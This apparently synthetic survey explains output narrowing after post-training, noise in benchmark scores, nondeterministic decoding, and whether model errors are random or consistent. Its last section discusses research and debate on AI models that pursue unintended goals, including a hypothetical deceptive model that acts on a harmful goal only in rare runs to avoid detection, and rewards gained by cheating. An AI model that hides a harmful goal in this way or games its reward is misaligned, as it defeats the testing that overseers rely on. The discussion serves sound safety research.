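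Reinforcement learning can also reduce the number of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe this as a frequent result of training on checkable answers, even though accuracy on a single attempt improves. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* cites evidence from six reinforcement learning algorithms. The trained models beat their base models when given a few attempts but fell behind when given tens or hundreds. Measuring success over many attempts still doesn't detect all narrowing. For example, if answers A and B are both correct, a model that used to give A 60% of the time and B 30% of the time, and now gives A 90% of the time and never B, has the same chance of success as before.

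### The role of the fine-tuning data

Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think narrowed sharply during fine-tuning because its examples came from only two models, but their design can't establish this. Think's and Instruct's examples also differed in subject and format, and the researchers didn't vary the number of sources alone. Instruct's fine-tuning also started from the fine-tuned Think model, not the base model, so diversity rose during that stage, from 38% of the base model's level to 62%. The rise could come from broader data or simply from retraining a model that had already narrowed. The researchers sometimes say only that the narrowing "co-varies" with the data, but their conclusion that the make-up of the data determines it goes further than their evidence.

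In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the data more directly. They fine-tuned a 2.5-billion-parameter model on sets of about 200,000 short stories, each set split evenly among 5, 14 or 48 topics. When the training stories covered fewer topics, the model's own stories were less varied in topic. The same happened when they restricted the narrator's persona.

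They also found that models that fitted their fine-tuning data more closely wrote less varied stories, and that more fine-tuning examples made the narrowing worse. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but after post-training the larger models usually wrote less varied stories than the smaller ones. This may be because larger models can fit the fine-tuning data better.

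A close fit isn't harmful in itself, however. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety by the chance that two independent answers match. For the 60/30/10 distribution, this chance is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 0.46. They prove that it differs between a model and its target by at most the square root of the divergence KL(p‖q). If the divergence is 0.01 nats, the difference is at most 0.1. A model that closely fits a varied target must therefore also give varied answers.

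The researchers gave four instruction-tuned models questions from three large opinion surveys, together with a description of a demographic group. In three of the models, two answers from the same model typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the answers of two real people from the group. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 human answers, all four models were typically within 10% of the human rate. Fine-tuning on fewer answers could move a model further from the human rate. On one survey, the model that started closest to that rate rose to 2.2 times it before falling back.

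On programming problems, the Qwen models started out more varied than human programmers and the Gemma models less varied. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved both towards the human level. More data reduced variety in Springer and colleagues' experiments but usually restored it in this study. The results differed because instruction datasets tend to contain a narrow range of answers, while survey data contain many people's answers to the same question.

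### Asking for more variety

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. Zhang and colleagues' method, verbalized sampling, prompts a model to "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". The most typical answer to a request for one joke is the most familiar joke, but a request for a distribution typically gets a varied list, so even a narrow model produces different jokes.

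In creative writing, the method increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, and larger models benefited more. In the final versions of Tulu 3, it kept diversity at around 30%, or about two-thirds of the base model's level. People who compared pairs of texts also noticed a difference. The table shows their average ratings, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Prompt | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
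|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for one text | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
| Ask for several texts | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| Ask for several with probabilities | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for several at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that asking for probabilities worked about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for all the answers. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers per question, the original verbalized-sampling prompt covered 78% of the possible answers, and the plain request covered 93%.

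Rewording the prompt can also make outputs more diverse. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) reports that simple rewordings increased measured diversity across 12 topics and 15 models, though it doesn't establish whether quality suffered. The effect varies by model. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), models wrote maths problems and feedback on essays, and prompting for diversity reduced the similarity of their responses by 28% for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but by only 12% for open-weight models. Fine-tuning the smaller open-weight models on the task reduced similarity by 21%, but only 75% of their feedback comments were then accurate and relevant.

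### Training for variety

Springer and colleagues' remedy starts in pretraining, where they add short labels to the training text for details such as topic, location and main characters. The model thereby learns a broad distribution of subjects. During fine-tuning, each answer also has labels, but the loss doesn't include them. The model therefore learns to write an answer that fits the labels without learning which labels are common in the fine-tuning data. When given a prompt, it first generates labels and then a matching response.

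At 2.5 billion parameters, the method closed about 85% of the gap in story diversity between the base model and the ordinarily fine-tuned one. Accuracy on GSM8K was 36.4%, compared with 35.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. Both parts of the method are necessary, since diversity fell close to the level of ordinary fine-tuning when the researchers left the labels out of pretraining or had the finished model answer without generating any labels. The largest of these models was pretrained on only 50 billion tokens, and existing models can't gain the full benefit without repeating their pretraining.

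Another approach changes the reward. Sinha and colleagues divide an answer's reward by how often the model gives it. If A and B are equally good but A is twice as common, each A gets half the reward of each B, which cancels A's advantage. Training then settles at equal shares instead of the original 2 to 1. This resembles the 1/q reward that makes cross-entropy match frequencies. GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the reward for good answers that the starting model rarely gives, and report more diversity without a loss of quality.

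In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) train models to sample from a requested distribution. Each training prompt asks for one random number from a named distribution, such as a bell curve with a given mean and spread. One version of the method trains the model on random draws from that distribution, so it learns the frequencies through ordinary cross-entropy. The other trains it on the exact target probability for every possible next token.

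They tried this on 12 models with 0.6 billion to 27 billion parameters. On 12 types of distribution that weren't in the training data, sampling error typically fell to between a half and a quarter of its original level. The models' answers in ordinary language also became more varied. When Qwen3 14B was asked 100 times for a random item, such as a city or an animal, the share of distinct answers rose from 11% to 49% after training with exact probabilities as targets.

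The training had drawbacks, especially in arithmetic, where GSM8K scores fell for many models. The share of distinct answers also fell in three small models. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, that share rose from 36% to 73%, but the model's score for useful variety on a separate test fell from 3.8 to 2.2. Baldelli and colleagues note that when someone can write the distribution down, a random number generator uses less compute and is exact. Their method is for requests such as "name a random city", where nobody has listed the possible answers or their probabilities.

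### When narrow outputs are better

Many users would choose the narrower model. In Karouzos and colleagues' tests, a judge model preferred stories by Think and Instruct to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. Reduced variety matters little to someone who wants one good story or the correct answer to a sum, but it matters more to someone who wants 20 different ideas, a simulated opinion survey or a fair account of a contested question. The diversity of Think's outputs fell by 78% on a set of prompts about values, though the measure can't show whether any viewpoints disappeared, or which ones.

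Post-training often makes models overconfident, and a model with narrow outputs can also make an error look reliable by giving the same wrong answer almost every time. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, every Olmo 3 model was less accurate when scored on the most common of 16 answers than on a single answer from greedy decoding. This was true of the base model too, so post-training didn't create the problem. But if a model usually repeats a misconception, narrowing its outputs removes the occasional correct answer that might have exposed the mistake.

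## How much benchmark scores vary from run to run

A benchmark score is usually the percentage of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly. A model that samples its answers will answer some questions differently on another run, so its score can change. A different set of questions would also have produced a different score. Many published scores don't account for one or both of these effects, so a lead of two or three points may be due to chance.

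### Prediction noise and data noise

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measures the two effects separately. Prediction noise is the variation that arises because a model gives different answers to the same question. Data noise is the variation that arises because a test holds only some of the questions it could have held. Their variances add up:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

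Suppose a model answers question i correctly with probability pᵢ, and these probabilities average p over the whole test. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the variances per question are

- total: p(1 − p)
- data: the average of (pᵢ − p)²
- prediction: the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Two models can have the same score and the same total variance for opposite reasons.

| | Model that guesses | Model that never changes its answers |
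|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer | 50% on every question | 100% on half the questions, 0% on the rest |
| Average score | 50% | 50% |
| Data variance | 0 | 0.25 |
| Prediction variance | 0.25 | 0 |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Two models can both average 50% on the same kind of question, one by guessing and the other by reliably knowing half the answers. On a test of 100 questions, both scores have a standard error of √(0.25/100), or 5 percentage points. If researchers repeat the test with the same questions, the guessing model's score typically varies by about 5 points, while the other model's score stays at 50%. If they write 100 new questions of the same kind, both scores typically vary by about 5 points. Rerunning a test therefore measures only the noise in a model's predictions, and a repeatable score can still be a rough estimate of the model's ability.

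Data noise matters for most benchmarks because they are meant to measure a broader ability than answering their particular questions. The exception is when the questions themselves are the goal, as they are for a learner driver who only needs to know the answers to a published list of theory exam questions.

Researchers can reduce prediction noise by sampling several answers to each question and averaging the results. With K answers to each of N questions, the standard error is

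√((data variance + prediction variance / K) / N)

More answers reduce only the second term. Reducing the data noise of a single model's score takes more questions.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

When two models take the same test, researchers can compare them question by question. This is a paired comparison, and the variance of the difference between models A and B is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

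The covariance is positive if the models tend to get the same questions right. A test with unusually hard questions then lowers both scores, and much of the effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

Suppose two models take a test of 400 questions. Both are right on 150 and both are wrong on 150. Model A alone is right on 60 and model B alone on 40, so A scores 52.5% and B scores 47.5%. If the scores are treated as unrelated, the 5-point difference has a standard error of 3.5 points, so A leads by 1.4 standard errors. In a paired analysis, which compares the models question by question, the standard error is 2.5 points, so A leads by 2.0 standard errors. By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which would happen 5% of the time by chance alone. A's lead is therefore significant only in the paired analysis.

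Pairing cannot cancel prediction noise, because the two models draw their answers independently. Two runs of the guessing model disagree on half the questions, so pairing them does not make the comparison more precise, whereas two runs of the model that never changes its answers agree on every question. Researchers also need to average over repeated answers to each question to get the full benefit of pairing.

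Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer each | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer each | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

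Wang explains this pattern with a simple model of question difficulty. On many benchmarks, a model is nearly always right on some questions and nearly always wrong on others, with fewer in between. Wang describes this with a U-shaped curve for which data noise and prediction noise each make up half of a single model's variance. Pairing cancels the data half if the same questions are hard for both models, and averaging removes the prediction half. Either method alone therefore lowers the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to 8. Using both removes nearly all the variance except what comes from questions on which the models actually differ.

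### Which kind of noise is larger

Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks and found that, in paired comparisons, prediction noise is usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the data error was typically less than half the prediction error. Wang's explanation is that developers train current models on similar data with similar methods, so models of similar ability tend to do poorly on the same questions.

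The balance between prediction noise and data noise depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Lowering the temperature therefore makes a score more repeatable but doesn't make a comparison between two models more reliable.

Data noise was smallest when the researchers compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, a saved version of a model. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the data error was about a sixth of the prediction error. Averaging 36 answers per problem would reduce the prediction error to the same level as the data error. The combined error would then be √2/6, or about 0.24, of the original prediction error, so the test could detect differences about a quarter as large as before. Further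 answers would help much less, because the data error would remain.

An unpaired analysis of the two training runs showed no meaningful difference. In a paired analysis with one answer per problem, the better run led by 1.7 standard errors. When Wang averaged the results over five consecutive checkpoints, the lead rose to 3.5 standard errors.

These findings apply to differences between models. A single model's score still has substantial data noise because questions vary in difficulty. All of the evidence comes from tests that mark answers right or wrong, so the balance may differ for tests that grade essays or conversations.

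### Averaging and majority voting

Averaging over repeated answers gives a more precise estimate of the same score, whereas majority voting, which takes the most common of several answers, changes the score itself. As in the earlier chain-of-thought example, a model that averages 60% can score close to 100% by majority vote. But if the correct answer has a probability of 40% and a single wrong answer has the other 60%, majority voting pushes the score towards zero.

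*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026) reports both average and majority-vote scores for small Qwen models. On 29 problems from the 2026 AIME mathematics competition, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 36.1% over 32 answers per problem and scored 51.7% by majority vote. Training can also move the two scores in opposite directions. The researchers trained another small model on the consensus among its own solutions to a set of maths problems, then tested it on 83 different problems from AMC, an easier competition. Its average rose from 67.6% to 68.2%, while its majority-vote score fell from 86.8% to 79.5%, a loss of six problems.

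An average can therefore mislead people who will use the model in another way. Wang gives an example in which model A is right 60% of the time on every question and model B 90% of the time. B's 30-point lead disappears once both models use majority voting. In another example, A is right 10% of the time on every question, while B is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the others. B averages 50% and A only 10%. But if a program can check the answers, as with formal proofs, A will eventually solve every problem, while B will never solve more than half.

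Such cases are most likely when one model has a narrower distribution than the other, which post-training often causes. Wang recommends averaging for controlled experiments that aren't expected to change how concentrated the answers are, or that don't aim to maximise the score on one benchmark.

Averaging can also make a trivial difference look important. With enough answers per question, researchers can show a statistically significant difference between a model with a 61% chance of being right on every question and one with a 60% chance, but they still have to decide whether one percentage point matters.

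### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical outputs

Greedy decoding, or a temperature of zero, should remove prediction noise. In practice, the same prompt often produces different texts even at this setting.

The variation begins with rounding. Computers store most of the numbers in a neural network with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so if it starts with 1,000 and adds 4 twice, it still has 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

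The order of the additions depends on how the software divides the work. A server usually processes requests from several users together, as a batch, to make better use of its chips. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers, a to d. With only one request, the chip may split the sum between two processors to save time, which gives (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, each processor has enough to do without splitting any sums, so it adds the numbers one after another. The last digits of the result can therefore differ even when the user's request is the same.

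*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes run-to-run variation to changes in batch size. Many other explanations attribute it to parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, but in the post's test, a graphics chip performed the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times with identical results. The calculations that language models normally use to produce text are repeatable for a given batch. Users can neither see nor control the batch size, which changes with the number of other people using the server.

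These rounding differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Suppose the two highest logits are 12.0001 and 12.0000. If rounding raises the second by 0.0002, greedy decoding switches to the other token. With ordinary sampling, the same change would shift the tokens' probabilities by only about 0.005 percentage points. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that a model completes with "eggs" after one calculation and "butter" after another, so the rest of the text builds on a different word.

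Thinking Machines Lab measured how much a model's output varies at temperature zero by giving Qwen3 235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The model wrote 80 different texts of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct. The experiment didn't measure how many texts contained different facts, but in a long calculation a similar difference in wording could change the final answer.

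### Making the output repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab solved this by rewriting the relevant programs so that they always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant programs, all 1,000 texts were identical. The new programs were slower in a separate test with a smaller model, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to process 1,000 requests, even after some optimisation.

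Developers soon added similar modes to widely used serving software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the version for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. In 50 trials with Qwen3 8B, the normal mode produced up to 18 different texts for a prompt, while the deterministic mode produced only one for each prompt. The deterministic mode can also repeat random sampling at higher temperatures if the user fixes the seed, the number that starts the random draws. It was about 34% slower on average, and LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

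*LLM-42* (2026) reports that one request that needs repeatable output can also slow other users' requests, because it can force the whole batch onto the slower programs. In one test, this reduced the server's output by 56%. Zhao and colleagues avoid most of this slowdown by filling empty places in the batch with dummy requests. This keeps the batch the same size, so the faster standard programs add numbers in the same order each time. Their method produced 15% to 324% more output than the batch-invariant approach. It guarantees repeatable output only with the same hardware, software and numerical settings, so two laboratories may still get different text.

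Besides batch size, the order of the calculations can also change when a server splits a long prompt into pieces or reuses stored results from an earlier request. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) varied these conditions and checked whether the logits stayed exactly the same. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four deterministic configurations they tested in SGLang and vLLM, another serving program, passed every check. With Gemma 3 4B, all four failed some checks of every kind. The researchers then built a system with a machine-checked proof of repeatability. The system passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models but was slower than the standard modes. A tiny mismatch in the logits won't necessarily change the chosen token, so these results don't show how often the final answers would have differed.

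Fixing the random seed makes a model repeat the same answers, but it doesn't make the score more representative, because another seed could give a higher or lower one. Wang calls fixing the seed brittle because any small change to the model produces a new set of answers.

### How much scores vary in practice

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran each of its tests 30 times. It compared 12 models, and ten strategies for using one model, such as writing a chain of thought or searching through many partial solutions. The six tasks included science problems, programming, sonnets and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document.

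On HotpotQA, the best strategy beat its closest competitor in 77% of head-to-head runs, and the best model beat its closest competitor in 88%. Running each of the two strategies once would therefore leave nearly a one-in-four chance that the better one doesn't win. If the scores follow a bell curve, averaging five runs of each strategy would raise the 77% to about 95%, but the result would apply only to these questions.

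The scores also varied under greedy decoding. For three strategies on three tasks, the spread at a temperature of zero was similar to the spread at 0.7, and in several cases wider. Potamitis and colleagues conclude that token sampling can't be the main cause, but they don't identify what is. Changes in batch size are one possible cause. Some strategies also make random choices of their own, and small differences can grow when a search calls the model many times.

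When the results are broken down by question, differences between whole runs explain only 1.2% of the variance for strategies and 0.6% for models. Most of the variance came from the choice of task, question and system. But about a quarter had no identified cause, and random changes in individual answers would mostly fall into this part. A model that gets one question right by chance isn't especially likely to do so on the next, so much of this random variation cancels out within a run, though enough remains to change the order of two systems with similar scores.

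Most attempts to reduce the spread failed. Clearer prompts and better software for reading the answers raised average scores, but the scores varied as much as before. More reasoning effort increased the cost without reliably improving accuracy or stability. But in an arithmetic puzzle called Game of 24, where search strategies normally rely on a model to judge partial solutions, replacing those judgements with exact ones raised scores and made them vary less.

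Other tests show how much the number of questions matters. *Jais 3* (2026) describes running each model in a family of Arabic language models three times per benchmark, and almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point. Gkountouras and colleagues retested fixed versions of a 4-billion-parameter model with three random seeds, averaging 32 answers per problem each time.

| Test | Questions | Answers per question in each run | Standard deviation between runs |
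|---|---|---|---|
| ArabicMMLU, general knowledge | about 14,000 | 1 | 0.2 points or less |
| AraDiCE-Culture, Arab culture | 180 | 1 | 1.3 points |
| AA-LCR-Ar, long documents | 100 | 1 | 3.1 points, up to 4.2 |
| AMC, mathematics | 83 | 32 | 0.2–0.8 points |
| AIME, mathematics | 30 | 32 | 0.7–1.2 points |

The AMC and AIME standard deviations are small because each score is averaged over 32 answers per problem. With one answer per problem, they would be √32, or about 5.7, times as large, which is about 4 to 7 points on AIME.

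Averaging didn't remove the noise from the choice of questions either. After Gkountouras and colleagues trained the model on AMC problems, its average score on the 2025 AIME rose by 2.5 points. With that noise included, the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 6.8. Scores also vary when the same training is repeated. Three identical training runs on the 2024 AIME problems gave scores of 46.0%, 46.2% and 42.6%.

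A standard deviation from three runs is a rough estimate, typically off by almost half. Wang shows that researchers can get a much more precise estimate from the same data by calculating the variance of the answers to each question and then averaging across questions. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the variance of the estimate based on whole-run scores was about 500 times that of the question-by-question estimate.

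### Rewording the prompt

The same request can be worded in many ways, and each wording gives a somewhat different distribution of answers. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models on summaries of 850 EU legal documents. It used a generic prompt, its standard prompt and a detailed prompt that asked for four specific sections.

Prompt wording affected scores much less than the choice of model did. A typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 between prompts, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. Yet some models moved by as many as seven places in the ranking. Many models in the middle had almost the same score, so a change of 0.01 or 0.02 could move one past several others. On average, about 84% of model pairs were in the same order under two different prompts. The strongest and weakest groups stayed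 clearly apart, and Dalerci and colleagues recommend reading the ranking as broad tiers.

Researchers disagree about how much of this sensitivity comes from the models and how much from the scoring. Suppose a program looks for the answer letter at the end of a response. If one prompt leads a model to write "The answer is B" and another leads it to write "B, because…", the program may mark the second response wrong. The score then changes with the wording of the prompt, even though the model chose B both times.

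Formatting and answer-extraction errors clearly cause some of the effect. The Jais developers found that models don't reliably follow formatting instructions and that rigid answer extraction can mark correct responses wrong, so they use a second model to find and grade the final answer. Potatmitis and colleagues raised the average score of every strategy by improving the prompts and the answer-reading software, but they changed both at once, so their test can't show how much of the gain came from better answers and how much from better scoring.

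The summaries in *MÖVE* had no answer letter to misread, but the scoring may still have contributed to the detailed prompt's higher scores. Two of the three measures compare a summary with a reference text, and the detailed prompt asked for the same sections as the reference. The third measure, factual correctness, also rose from 0.507 with the generic prompt to 0.534 with the detailed one, which suggests that some of the improvement was real. A more direct test would regrade the same responses with a more flexible method. If the gap between prompts shrank, the scoring would account for the part that disappeared.

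Using a model as a judge adds noise to benchmark scores. Dalerci and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as a judge at temperature zero with a fixed seed, and its scores still varied between runs. When they compared three judge models, scores differed two to four times as much between judges as between runs of the same judge. Rerunning one judge would therefore show only the smaller source of variation.

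### What a report of a score should state

A reader needs to know what the score measures and which kinds of noise the error bar covers. A sound report would state:

- the number of questions and the number of answers sampled for each
- the exact model version, prompt, temperature, truncation and reasoning effort
- how the software extracted and graded the answers, including the name of any judge model
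- whether the score is an average, a majority vote or the best of several attempts
- the standard error, and whether it covers prediction noise, data noise or both
- for a comparison, the paired difference between the models and its standard error

Potatmitis and colleagues recommend showing the spread of scores and costs across runs, because an expensive system can fail on one run and succeed on another. Wang recommends publishing the results for each question, ideally with several answers per question, so that others can calculate paired differences between any two models.

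Wang points out that the report on Meta's Llama 3 gives unpaired error bars, which depend only on the score and the number of questions and are too wide for comparing models. The confidence intervals for Terminal-Bench, a test of fewer than 100 tasks for AI agents, are based on repeated runs of the same tasks, so they leave out data noise, the variation that comes from which tasks are included.

When a report gives no error bar, a reader can still roughly estimate one. Wang found that if two similar models answer each question once, the standard error of the paired difference is usually close to √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the score and N is the number of questions. The rule is less accurate on multiple-choice tests where models do little better than chance. If two models score around 70%, the difference between them would have to be about 4 points to be significant on a 500-question test,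 9 points on a 100-question test, and 16 points on a 30-question competition paper.

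## Whether a model's failures are random or consistent

Developers need to know whether a model's failures are consistent or random, as well as how common they are. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer every time someone asks a certain question, testing that question once reveals the problem, but asking again or taking a majority vote won't fix it. If the chatbot gives that answer only once in 1,000 attempts, asking again almost always produces a safe response, but a short test will probably miss the danger.

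The distinction between random and consistent failures also affects predictions about more advanced AI. One fear is that a very capable system will consistently pursue a goal its developers didn't intend. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned whether such a system would be that consistent, since people are intelligent but often act in self-defeating ways. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), including Sohl-Dickstein, developed a way to measure this consistency. The work was part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

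### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Hägele and colleagues ask a model the same question many times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the fraction of the error that comes from variance:

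error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

The share of a model's error that comes from variance is 0 if the model makes exactly the same error every time, and close to 1 if its answers vary but are right on average. For a whole test, this share is the sum of the variance over all questions divided by the total error.

The table shows four models answering a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is A. Bias² is the sum of the squared differences between a model's answer frequencies and the ideal of 100% for A and 0% for the rest. Variance is 1 minus the sum of the squared answer frequencies.

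| Model | A | B | C | D | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong in the same way | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| One favourite mistake | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| Scattered mistakes | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| Nearly always right | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.001 | 0.059 | 98% |

The two models in the middle have the same accuracy and the same total error, 1.2. Prediction noise in their scores would also be the same, because a score changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong. Error-incoherence also reflects switches from one wrong answer to another.

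Error-incoherence depends on how far a model's average answer is from correct, as well as on how random its answers are. A model that chose each option 25% of the time would have an error-incoherence of only 50%, because its average answer is also far from correct. The most accurate model in the table has the highest error-incoherence.

This example uses squared differences, known as the Brier score. The paper's main results for multiple-choice questions use the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, but the patterns were similar with both.

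### What the experiments found

Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models. The questions came from MMLU, GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions) and Model-Written Evals, which covers safety topics such as self-preservation. On GPQA and MMLU, they also varied the example questions in the prompt, so the variance on those two benchmarks includes the effects of both the prompt and random sampling. For the software problems in SWE-bench, they compared which tests the model's code passed on each run.

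Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length, or with the number of actions on SWE-bench, across all tasks and commercial models. Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. To check, the researchers split the answers to each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The two halves had similar accuracy, but error-incoherence was much higher in the half with more reasoning.

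*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation, which is that answers with long reasoning may vary more because of the questions, whichever model is answering. A short plausible argument may support only one or two of the options, while a longer one could support any of them. The comparison can't rule this out, because the models determined how long each answer was. When the researchers instead gave the models larger reasoning budgets, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. There is therefore good evidence that longer reasoning is correlated with more scattered errors, but not that it causes them.

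Larger models made fewer errors, but the effect of size on error-incoherence depended on question difficulty. In the Qwen3 family, which went up to 32 billion parameters, error-incoherence fell with size on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Bias fell with size at about the same rate for all questions, while variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 models did not on the hardest MMLU questions.

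Averaging E independent answers reduces error-incoherence because it divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. For the model with scattered mistakes in the table, averaging nine answers would cut the variance from 0.72 to 0.08 and the error-incoherence from 60% to 14%. The researchers confirmed the effect with o4-mini on GPQA, averaging up to 32 answers. An agent often can't use this method because it can't take back an email or restore a deleted database to try again.

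### Accidents or wrong goals

Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of future AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown. They make an exception for failures that come from training a model on a badly chosen goal, such as a reward it can get by cheating. Their tasks had clear, well-chosen targets, so the experiments couldn't show how common failures from badly chosen goals would be.

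In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, RobertM disputed the inference. One objection is that error-incoherence is a relative measure. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of nearly 100%, which doesn't show that it would be harmless if it were far more capable than people. One of the researchers replied in the comments that such a model would still be preferable, because any unintended goal would differ between runs. The researcher added that AI companies work to reduce the total error, and that the paper is about what the remaining errors look like.

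This reply treats bias as a sign of a consistent goal, but bias can have other causes. A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia has an error-incoherence of zero because of a misconception, not a goal. A model with a harmful goal can also have high error-incoherence. Suppose it pursues that goal only when it finds a good opportunity, in one run out of 1,000. If harmful runs count as 1 and harmless ones as 0, bias² is 0.001² and variance is 0.001 × 0.999, so the error-incoherence is 99.9%. The researcher argued that a deceptive model would show up as bias because it would consistently achieve the same unwanted outcome. That is true if the model acts on its goal in most runs, but not if it waits for rare opportunities.

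The two sides also disagree about model size. RobertM argues that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. The researcher on the other side pointed to two settings in which error-incoherence clearly rose with capability. In one, networks with at most about 5 million parameters learned to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards a function's minimum, and bias fell faster than variance as the networks got larger. The other was a 2023 survey in which 11 people ranked AI models, animals, humans and organisations by intelligence or coherence. Neither provides much evidence about large language models, for which the results are mixed.

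After the criticism, the researchers revised their blog post to describe the relationship with model size as inconsistent. One of them also said "coherence" was a confusing name and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead.

### Newer measurements

The models in the study date from summer 2025 or earlier. Several studies of newer models suggest that many errors are consistent, though none calculates error-incoherence.

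The clearest evidence comes from *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), in which vision-language models followed paths in images and reported sequences of eight colours. When two runs of a model both failed on the same image, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model. Independent guesses would rarely match, because there are so many possible sequences. But GPT-5.4's two answers differed in more than half of these shared failures.

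*MortarBench* (2026) tests AI agents on mortgage applications, using two versions of the documents for each question. Agents were 3 to 11 times as likely to get one version wrong when they got the other wrong as when they got it right. The paper concludes that most errors come from consistent false beliefs. That conclusion is too strong, because random errors can produce the same ratio if they are concentrated on hard questions. Suppose a model always gets 80% of the questions right and guesses separately on each version of the rest, with a 50% chance of being right. Its chance of an error on the second version is 50% after an error on the first and 5.6% after a correct answer, which is a ratio of 9.

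Consistent failures also occur in long tasks. *Memphis* (2026) describes an agent called Sol whose simulated project involved finding and setting up lights. Sol repeated the same failure on each random seed in all three rounds. It had equipment wired too late on one seed, stopped looking for lights on another, and improvised stands on a third. This small case study shows that failures can look random across situations but recur within the same one.

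How much behaviour varies between runs also depends on the model. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ranked four models by consistency and found the same order on HotpotQA and SWE-bench.

Given these results, it isn't safe to assume that current models' failures are mostly random. The results don't contradict the finding that errors become more scattered as reasoning gets longer, because none of the studies tested that.

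### Why small tests miss rare failures

If a model gives a harmful response with probability p, the chance that n independent samples are all harmless is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.1%, 100 samples miss the problem 90% of the time. A million uses would produce about 1,000 harmful responses.

| Harmless samples in a row | Chance of this if p is 0.1% | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 3% |
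| 1,000 | 37% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | less than 0.01% | 0.03% |

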